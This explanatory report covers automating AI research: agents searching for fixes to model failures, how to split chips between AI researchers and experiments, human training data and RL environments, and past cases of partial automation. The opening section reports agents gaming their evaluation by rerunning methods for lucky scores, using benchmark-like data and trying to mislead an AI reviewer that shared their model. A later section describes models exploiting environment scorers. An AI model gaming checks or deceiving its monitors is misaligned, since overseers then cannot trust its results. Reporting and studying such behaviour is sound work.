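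The design guarded against several kinds of false gain. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count. Before each run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the results. Other copies of Claude checked the code against that paper and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The researchers also hid one more benchmark from the agents, so a method that was merely lucky on the visible ones would have no particular advantage on it.

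For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also outperformed the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers picked for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behavior in nearly all the simulated conversations that an AI auditor designed to provoke it. Optimizing for only one benchmark did not produce a method that generalized, which suggests that the careful scoring was essential.

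Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison heavily favors the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' winning score was the best of about 150. For three of the failures, no human idea scored above zero while also preserving the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. The results on the hidden benchmark are stronger evidence than this comparison that the agents' methods were good.

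An AI monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, which is the same error as testing many useless changes and reporting the best. In others, the agent used training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the AI reviewer. None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed cheating that the agents also failed to recognize. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

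In these experiments AI did most of the checking as well as most of the research. Agents can also rerun experiments with new seeds, tune old methods properly and look for errors in one another's code, but none of that makes a long training run finish sooner. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because a 30-minute experiment cannot reveal them. They suggest training models to predict which methods will work, so laboratories can save expensive tests for the most promising ones. In the example with 1,000 changes, raising the share of useful ideas from 2% to 10% before any testing would raise the share of real improvements among changes that pass the first test from 25% to 64%.

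## Dividing computing power between automated researchers and their experiments

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running automated researchers and testing the ideas those researchers propose. The best split depends on how well extra thinking can make up for running fewer experiments. This is also the main unknown in the dispute over whether a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent a software intelligence explosion.

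### The best split in a simple model

Greenblatt gives a formula for this trade-off in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He takes software progress to be proportional to

labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling only labor raises it by 46%, and doubling only experiment compute raises it by 37%. The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, with either input having the larger exponent. He offers the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

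Suppose a laboratory has C chips left after serving its customers and training its main models, and gives a share s of them to AI researchers. Its human staff supply H units of labor. Each chip that runs AI researchers supplies q units, and AI can do every research task. Progress is then proportional to

(H + qsC)^0.55 × ((1 − s)C)^0.45

At the best split, moving one more chip in either direction gains nothing. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives

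0.55qC / (H + qsC) = 0.45 / (1 − s)

which rearranges to

s = 0.55 − 0.45H/(qC)

If AI does all the labor, H is zero and AI researchers should get 55% of the chips. If qC is below about 0.82H, the formula gives a negative share, so the laboratory should not run AI researchers. Taking the first 1% of the chips away from experiments slows progress by about 0.45%. Using those chips to run AI researchers speeds it up by 0.55% multiplied by qC/H, which doesn't make up for the loss if qC is below about 0.82H. A company with 4,000 researchers should therefore run AI researchers only if all its chips could do the work of more than about 3,300 people.

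In the table, labor and progress are multiples of what the laboratory has when people do all the research and every chip runs experiments.

| AI labor if every chip ran researchers (qC/H) | Best share for AI researchers | Total labor | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 51% | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 54% | 28 | 4.4 |

AI researchers take chips away from experiments, so the first gains in labor only offset that loss. With 45% of the chips left for experiments, progress would fall to 70% of its old pace if labor stayed the same. Labor would have to rise to about 1.9 times its old level to make up for this. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents, the best share of chips for AI researchers is 70% or 30%, and labor would have to rise to 1.7 or 2.3 times its old level, respectively.

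The 55% figure is probably too high, for two reasons. First, Greenblatt's exponent describes researchers who work faster, but many of the extra chips would be used to run more copies, which adds less useful labor. If useful labor grows only as the 0.3 power of the number of researchers, as Greenblatt and Lifland assumed for AutomatedCorp, the exponent on the number of AI researchers falls to about 0.17 and their best share of the chips to about 27%. Second, AI cannot yet do every task. Where people remain necessary, extra AI labor reaches the ceilings in the task model, so the laboratory should stop adding AI researchers sooner. Tadepalli, whose model includes those ceilings, leaves the division of compute to future research.

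The exponents also determine how much a given labor uplift speeds up progress. Greenblatt calculates that a fourfold uplift would make software progress about 2.15 times faster if experiment compute stayed the same. If the AI providing the uplift took a fifth of the chips away from experiments, progress would be about 1.9 times faster. He attributes a third of all AI progress to larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 5.3. Kwa guesses that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace of research and development, which is very close to what an exponent of 0.55 implies. Anthropic, by contrast, estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Greenblatt reads this as a 40-fold uplift, which in his formula would mean a labor exponent of only about 0.25. He doubts that Anthropic's survey measured labor uplift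 in this sense, so the disagreement may be partly about definitions.

### If experiments limit what labor can achieve

Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. The best share of computing power for AI researchers therefore approaches 55% no matter how little computing power AI labor requires, and enough labor can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Neither is true if σ is below 1.

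Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines this case with the formula

progress = [½ · labor^ρ + ½ · experiment compute^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ and both inputs are multiples of their present levels. Davidson works through ρ = −0.2, which means a σ of about 0.83. As labor grows without limit, labor^(−0.2) shrinks to zero. With experiment compute fixed at 1, progress approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could then make software progress no more than 32 times faster.

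Davidson's ceiling assumes that the extra labor uses none of the chips that experiments need. If AI does all the labor on the same chips, the best split satisfies

s / (1 − s) = (qC/H)^(σ−1)

where H is now the size of the human staff that the AI replaces. Since σ − 1 is negative, cheaper AI labor should get a smaller share.

| AI labor if every chip ran researchers (qC/H) | Best share for AI researchers | Progress |
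| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 32% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 6.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 18 |

Once a few chips can supply plenty of ideas, the laboratory makes more progress by using the rest to test them. Even with enough chips to replace the staff a million times over, progress reaches only a little over half of Davidson's ceiling. The ceiling also depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. With the same ρ, the ceiling is 32 when the weight on experiments is 0.5, 13 when it is 0.6, and 98 when it is 0.4.

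### Estimates from what companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assume that companies buy research as cheaply as they can. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company should use more compute per researcher, and the size of this response gives σ:

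ln(compute / staff) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

This calculation gave a σ of 2.58, so labor could easily replace compute. Whitfill and Wu then repeated it using the number of experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, instead of the amount of compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

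An invented example shows how the same history can imply such different values of σ. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much per researcher. If compute is treated as the input, σ is 2. But suppose the company's largest model has also become 100 times bigger, so that a full-sized experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, even though they have become more expensive, so treating them as the input gives a σ of 0.

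Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first calculation were correct, taking the size of the training runs into account should not have changed the result. It did, which favors the second calculation, but the data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, and applied this ratio to every company and year. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates of σ, but if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Epoch AI also cautions that it is unclear what the two reported spending figures cover.

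The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check. The first varied much more, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1 and so would imply a ceiling, though a high one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

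### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

The choice between the two estimates depends largely on how big a useful experiment has to be. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million for the final training runs of the models it released. If the other $4.5 billion had all gone to tests costing $5 million each, or 1% of the spending on final runs, OpenAI could have run 900 of them. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts the AI workforce at the point of full automation at 20,000 copies running at 50 times human speed, equivalent to a million human researchers. OpenAI's 2024 budget would give them one test a year for about every 1,100 researcher-equivalents. If tests a hundred times smaller were good enough, there would be one for every 11.

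The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and so did that of multi-query attention, a 2019 change that reduces the memory a transformer needs. Epoch AI explains that researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which rarely ran short of memory, so its benefits were not obvious right away. It later became an important part of large language models. Epoch AI also suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from scaling up a handful of such changes. But someone could in principle have foreseen the value of multi-query attention without a large experiment, by calculating how much memory larger models would need.

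Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. They consider it unclear whether this is the case. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research might improve the methods for doing so. Automated researchers could do much of that work, but they would still need some large runs to check the extrapolations.

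Davidson makes a historical argument against the need for large experiments. He says that over ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero but weaker evidence against a value like 0.8, because the number of researchers rose quickly and could have made up for some of the lost experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

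Better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on such models. Forethought notes that this has happened before. In Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, this gain disappears because the company uses the better algorithm to make its largest model more capable, so a near-frontier experiment takes as much compute as before. A company could instead stop raising the ability of its models for a while and use the spare compute to run more experiments. At first, its AI researchers would need less compute but be no smarter. Even so, this would weaken the assumption that an essential input is fixed.

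That assumption matters for Whitfill and Wu's conclusion about an intelligence explosion. They show that if σ is below 1 and experiment compute is fixed, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. If better software also supplies more useful experiments, their condition is too strict.

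### How hard the ceiling is

Davidson reports that estimates for labor and capital in other industries put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap the pace of software progress at between 2 and 100 times its present level. He objects that many of these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. Automated research could increase labor by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the estimated caps, but not to think the true cap is higher.

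Davidson points out that the industrial estimates measure the effect of having more workers, while AI researchers might also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every employee of an AI company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was sixfold. The sample is tiny and the answers are guesses, but better researchers can clearly get more from each experiment, and data on the number of factory workers would not show this.

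Davidson adds that industries replace one input with another more easily over long periods, because they find new methods of production. AI researchers who think very quickly might reorganize their work in days or weeks, but they could still need experiments to find out whether the new methods worked, which could slow the change. He also argues that AI can improve by several routes, including better software around existing models and better data, and that a compute shortage would have to block all of them. This is plausible for modest gains, but nobody has shown that any of these routes could sustain a very large acceleration with little testing.

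His remaining reason is that he finds a maximum speedup below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labor could do, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. This is an intuition about the quantity in dispute, and he accepts that a skeptic could believe the maximum is lower.

Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and says the choice within this range makes little difference until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But the choice seems to matter earlier. With equal weights, fixed experiment compute and 1,000 times as much labor, progress is about 10 times faster at −0.2 and 32 times faster at 0. He tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means software gains equivalent to at least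 a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year, without more hardware.

### How companies divide their chips

Company accounts could provide a good deal of evidence about the best split. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys its inputs at the lowest cost, each input's share of its research budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. The 55% result is an example. Spending only 5% of the research budget on running AI researchers would show that a company expected little from adding more of them.

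Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that share at any company, but they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Taken at face value, this would put the labor exponent near one third, close to the lower of Greenblatt's alternatives. However, the rest of the cost includes final training runs as well as experiments, and a company that cannot find enough good researchers may spend less on labor than it would like.

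More is known about how laboratories divide compute between experiments and final training runs. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 imply that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to work outside the final runs, including experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Epoch AI reports a similar pattern at other laboratories. These figures do not separate experiments from the production of training data.

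They also predate heavy use of coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, and could have ended anywhere from a fraction of a percent to a large part of the total. The growth shows that OpenAI found AI labor worth many more chips than before, but not how close the company was to the best split between AI labor and experiments.

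AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will eventually use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. AI researchers would then get about 13–22% of the compute for those two uses. With Greenblatt's exponents and AI doing all the labor, that split would achieve only about 60–78% of the best possible progress. The AI researchers' share is much closer to the 27% that follows if extra copies add little, and it would also make sense if experiments were hard to replace. Another 20% of the company's compute would go to synthetic training data.

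Companies can also buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centers have enough power capacity for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and reports that OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Growth like this lets a company add AI researchers without cutting its experiments, but the company still needs to know where the next chip would be most useful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest finding out by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

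## Human data, feedback and training environments

The inputs to AI research are labor, computing power and data. A laboratory can run more AI researchers by buying more chips, but much of its data still comes from people or from experiments in the physical world. If better models keep needing such data, its supply could limit progress even after AI has taken over the research.

### What models still take from people

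Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons. When GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current, Palazzolo's *Are We Running Out of Training Data?* cited a forecast from Stanford's AI Index Report that high-quality text would probably run out that year. Models kept improving, partly because companies turned to other kinds of data. Chan and colleagues now expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028.

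The other kinds are scarcer and cost more. In a demonstration, an expert solves a problem and explains the solution, and the model learns to imitate it. For preference judgments, people choose the better of two answers. The company trains a second model to predict their choices and uses its predictions as rewards, which helps with qualities that are hard to define, such as tone. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain. An expert writes it once, and an AI grader can apply it to thousands of answers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) reported that people still wrote most rubrics, although some companies were trying to have models write them.

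A reinforcement learning environment yields even more training from an expert's time, because a model can practise in it repeatedly without human supervision.

### How a company builds an environment

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI companies for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026). One of their example environments is a copy of Excel in which a model has to turn a raw dataset into a table of revenue by region.

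First, someone writes the task, the request the model will receive. One founder said that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting models matter more here than machine learning skill. Engineers prepare the starting state, in this case a working copy of the program with the raw data loaded. They also give the model its tools, the actions it can take, such as clicking a cell, typing or running code. One copy can serve hundreds of tasks, but it must behave like the real program. A researcher at an AI company complained that many environments are useless because their builders let AI write a buggy imitation.

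The scorer compares the finished table with a reference solution. A model might pass by typing in the right totals without building the table. In programming environments, models have looked up later versions of the code that contained the fix. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing and repair.

Finally, the builders adjust the difficulty of the tasks. Common training methods compare a model's attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 2%, this is 73% for 64 attempts and 92% for 128, so a company can train on harder tasks by paying for more attempts. If the model never succeeds,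 a second person may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible. Companies may drop a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%, so they need harder tasks as models improve.

AI already does much of this work for programming tasks, and less of it for office work.

| Step | Repairing code | Office work, such as the spreadsheet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | AI finds it in programmers' past work or inserts a bug | Experts write it |
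| Starting state | AI writes the installation instructions | Engineers copy the program, often with AI |
| Tools | Engineers adapt standard software | Engineers adapt standard software |
| Scorer | Tests that programmers already wrote | Experts write solutions and rubrics, and AI can apply the rubrics |
| Checks against exploitation | People and AI | People and AI |
| Difficulty | Models attempt the task | Models attempt it, and an expert may if they all fail |

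Kourabi and Patel describe how programming tasks can be produced automatically. SWE-rebench started from 450,000 pull requests and used a language model to write the installation instructions for each piece of software. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's original fix and passed after it, and if the fix broke nothing else. After all the filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, or about 5%. A related system, SWE-smith, has a language model insert bugs into working code and keeps those that break an existing test. Both systems depend on code that people wrote, so they get more tasks out of human work but don't replace it. Passing the tests also doesn't show that a fix is well designed.

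### What it costs and who supplies it

Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000 and a good copy of Slack about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute, so a badly made task can waste more money in compute than it cost to write. By this estimate, a $20,000 website with 300 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $320,000 to build and $720,000 to train on.

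AI companies' total spending on data is very uncertain, but *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, cites rough estimates from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion in 2025. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on environments alone. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing, put Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars. Wing expected spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still leave it well below $1 billion.

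More than 35 companies sell training environments, according to Kourabi and Patel, and firms that recruit experts have joined them. The largest of these recruiters include Surge, Handshake and Mercor. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026. That rate is extrapolated from one very good month. Its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

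Most of this money goes to people. In February, Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) put Mercor's payments to contractors at over $1.5 million a day, with some experts earning up to $100 an hour. By July the payments exceeded $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Models improved quickly over those months, so AI was evidently not replacing paid experts overall. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models improve. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells that knowledge, and the growth in payments could also come from companies training their models for more professions.

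Spending on data is still small compared with spending on chips. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. Human data could still be the main constraint, because companies may not be able to buy much more of it at the quality they need. One founder said their company could earn more if it could produce good tasks faster.

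### Why this could slow automated research

A skill with no quick automatic check needs feedback from people or the physical world, and extra AI labor doesn't make that feedback arrive sooner. Suppose a model needs 100 rounds of feedback to learn something, and each round depends on the last. The 100 rounds take about 17 hours if each is a ten-minute run of software tests, but 300 days if each is a three-day biology experiment. A thousand times as many AI researchers could try more ideas in each round, but the rounds would be just as long. Cost also limits how many ideas they could try. Kourabi and Patel note that one biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little.

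In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* applied this argument to AI research. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that AI would need new data to master research. Research requires skills such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of parallel projects and running enormous computing clusters. People learn these skills through experience, and much of what they know is not written down.

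Reed also imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and advising the AI when it had problems. He suspected that the AI's developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would then have to learn how to use the data. Such delays could stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years. The TSMC example is weaker evidence against a software intelligence explosion, which by definition doesn't need better chips, but Reed's point about unwritten research skills still applies directly to that case.

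Some necessary experts are also rare. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Writing the tasks requires people who are very good at such attacks, and McIntyre told Transformer that only a limited number are available to hire. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts wasn't that hard, and that managing them and checking their work was harder. Both could be right, since there are far more accountants than elite hackers. The difference matters because AI can help check work but can't quickly increase the supply of elite hackers.

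### How AI could get around the shortage

The simplest way is for models to produce their own training data and keep only what passes a check. Checking a mathematical answer is often easier than finding it, so a model can attempt many problems and learn from its correct solutions. This works only as well as the check, and if few of the answers are right, even a fairly accurate check can let through many wrong ones, as with the 1,000 candidate changes. A formal proof checker avoids this problem, but nothing like it exists for legal advice or research plans.

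Companies can also train small models on the output of large ones. Transformer notes that this is routine, and that Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of illicitly using its models this way. The method is a cheap way to catch up, but it is less useful to a company that already has the best model.

AI could build more of the environments too. Reuters' *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that at the data company Snorkel, experts design the scenarios, tasks and rubrics while AI does much of the quality control. Snorkel's CEO, Alex Ratner, expects all useful training data to need both some human input and automation for the foreseeable future. If AI cut an expert's work on each task from five hours to one, the same experts could produce five times as many tasks. To produce 50 times as many, they could spend only six minutes on each.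 Models may eventually write good rubrics themselves, and Kourabi and Patel see a lot of promise in this, but a model that can't recognize good work in a field will have trouble writing a rubric for it.

Better sample efficiency (learning more from the same amount of data) would help in every field. In the biology example, a model that needed ten rounds instead of 100 would finish in 30 days instead of 300. Davidson, the Forethought researcher, told Transformer that large gains are clearly possible because people learn from so little data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, far less than Waymo's cars needed. The gap is still enormous after accounting for the 16 years or so that the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move.

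Reed doubts that automated researchers would close the gap quickly, because inventing a new way of learning is probably one of the things they would do worst. He adds that even a very efficient learner can't learn from data that nobody has collected. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because a more efficient learner would need less new data, which people could collect sooner.

The best reply is that AI research already has much of the fast feedback it needs. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can change a training method, see the result and learn which changes speed up their own progress. AI companies also employ the relevant experts and have data on their own workflows that nobody else has. Some researchers are deliberately producing more of this data, and Drew's *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs* describes them as training their own replacements.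 A shortage of doctors or lawyers willing to write tasks would therefore do little to stop the feedback loop from starting. A shortage of examples of good long-term research decisions could be a bigger obstacle, because even AI companies need months to judge those decisions.

### Whether the gains carry over to other fields

Davidson expects AI to learn mostly from digital environments and then need only a small sample of human examples in other fields. He argues that an AI that could quickly learn to practise law, play video games and predict drug discoveries would probably have found a general way of learning. Its legal knowledge would still be no use in medicine, but it would learn medicine faster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead expects models to need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field where they are to be competent.

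The evidence so far favors Patel, at least for present methods. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees found that mathematics tasks, which are easy to make, improve other abilities less than other tasks do. AI companies also keep buying tasks in finance, medicine and music, which would make little sense if practice in mathematics and code were enough. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that excelled at the engineering still misjudged when an idea had received a fair test, although both skills belong to the same job.

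On GDPval, OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human professional's about 71% of the time. But companies were by then already training models on professional work with help from experts, so the score can't be used to tell how much of this performance came from practice on coding tasks.

These observations are also weak evidence about a future system that learns much more efficiently. Even Dataconomy's (2025) report on the rush to build environments quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as optimistic about environments but pessimistic about reinforcement learning as a way to learn from them. A direct test would be to train models only in fields with automatic scorers, then count how many human examples each one needed to reach a professional standard in a new field. If that number fell sharply from one generation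 to the next, Davidson would probably be right.

AI research could speed up a great deal while progress in other fields still depends on human and physical feedback. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that AI will surpass people in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does in general. The speedup would then be much larger for some abilities than for others, so a single number for it could be misleading.

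## Past cases in which one stage of research was automated

Drug companies, chip designers and software developers have each automated one stage of their work while other stages stayed slow. Enough time has passed to compare the gain at the automated stage with the gain in their final output.

### Drug discovery

To develop a drug, a company chooses a target in the body, usually a protein involved in a disease, and looks for a molecule that acts on it. It tests promising molecules in cells and animals, then in people. In the late twentieth century, companies automated much of the search for molecules. Combinatorial chemistry let chemists make large families of related compounds at once, and robots tested those compounds against a target, a method called high-throughput screening. DNA sequencing also became far cheaper, which helped researchers find new targets.

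In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell compares the gains in such tools with Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips. Sequencing improved even faster than chips did. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell roughly a hundredfold, equivalent to halving every nine years. In 2012, Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards.

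Regulators continued to approve 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, while companies spent more and more on each one. Approvals have since roughly doubled, and approvals per dollar have recovered modestly. The recovery is smaller than it looks, because more of the new drugs treat rare diseases and so have fewer potential patients.

Scannell thinks the slow step is finding out which molecules help people. Companies use tests in cells and animals to decide what to try in patients, and for many diseases these tests predict the outcome poorly. He argues that better predictions usually matter more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many molecules. A small calculation shows why this can be true. Suppose a company tests N molecules and picks the one with the highest score. If scores and true benefits both follow bell curves with a correlation of r, the expected benefit of the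 chosen molecule is

r · m(N)

where m(N) is the expected highest score among N molecules, and both benefit and score are in standard deviations above the average. With 100 molecules, m is about 2.5, and with 10,000 it is about 3.9. At a correlation of 0.3, testing 100 times as many molecules raises the expected benefit from 0.75 to 1.16. Raising the correlation to 0.5 while still testing only 100 raises it to 1.25.

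The decline has other explanations. Standards of evidence and ethics are stricter than in the 1950s and 1960s, when doctors tried drugs on patients in ways that would horrify people today but may have been extremely productive. New drugs also have to compete with old ones. After a drug's patent expires, generic versions often sell for about a tenth of the branded price, and generics now fill over 90% of US prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. Companies therefore have little reason to develop a slightly better antidepressant, and turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has a long history of failure.

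This last explanation partly overlaps with Scannell's point about poor tests. Diseases with good laboratory tests, such as bacterial infections, got effective drugs first. The remaining diseases are hard to find drugs for partly because nobody has a good test for them. Scannell doubts that researchers are running out of molecules or targets, since the number of possible compounds is practically infinite.

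No one can say how much each cause contributed, and the decline might have been even worse without the new tools. The history is therefore good evidence that a huge gain at one stage can fail to raise overall productivity, but not that the gain was worthless. Cheap sequencing clearly helped with some rare genetic diseases. It let researchers match patients to the fault that caused their illness and build laboratory tests that predicted well, so it improved the slow step as well as the fast one.

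### Chip design

Early chip designers drew circuits by hand, but software now does most of this work. Engineers use a specialized programming language to describe what a circuit should do, a synthesis program turns the description into logic gates, and a layout program arranges the gates and the wires between them. The first microprocessors in the early 1970s had a few thousand transistors, and today's large chips have tens of billions. Smaller transistors made this growth physically possible, but no team could have drawn circuits this large by hand.

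Engineers still have to check that a design works before a factory makes it. The number of possible states of a circuit doubles with every extra bit of memory, so a circuit with 300 bits has more states than the observable universe has atoms. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of these states directly. Mathematical methods can rule out some errors in every state at once, but only errors that violate requirements somebody has stated precisely.

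Checking chip designs, known as verification, takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 participants. In the same survey, most projects were behind schedule, and only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough, down from 14.4% in 2024. The 2024 figure was already the lowest in two decades, according to Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024).

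These numbers are not evidence that design tools got worse, because chips now contain more processors, depend more on software and have stricter safety and security requirements. Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, warns against reading the results as separate causal claims. Wang adds that changes in the mix of projects, their target schedules and the definition of success make it hard to compare years. A company that attempts a much more ambitious chip may fail the first time and still end up with a better product than before.

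Wang found no public record of whether engineers get design changes accepted faster than in past decades. One team designed and manufactured eleven chips in five years by writing programs that generated families of designs, but nobody ran the same projects without those programs for comparison. Automated layout and synthesis coincided with enormous growth in what chips can do, while verification remained slow and expensive. Unlike the drug companies, chip designers also had steadily improving transistors, so their success doesn't show how much design automation would have achieved alone.

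### Software

The best measurements come from software, where researchers can follow the same work from the first line of code to a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of AI tools using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, supervised agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and return a finished proposal.

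Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. A comparison with non-adopters from the same year would have been less reliable, because some of them probably used AI privately. They then compared each developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with output in the 11 weeks before it. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered, packaged version of a program.

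| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 25% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

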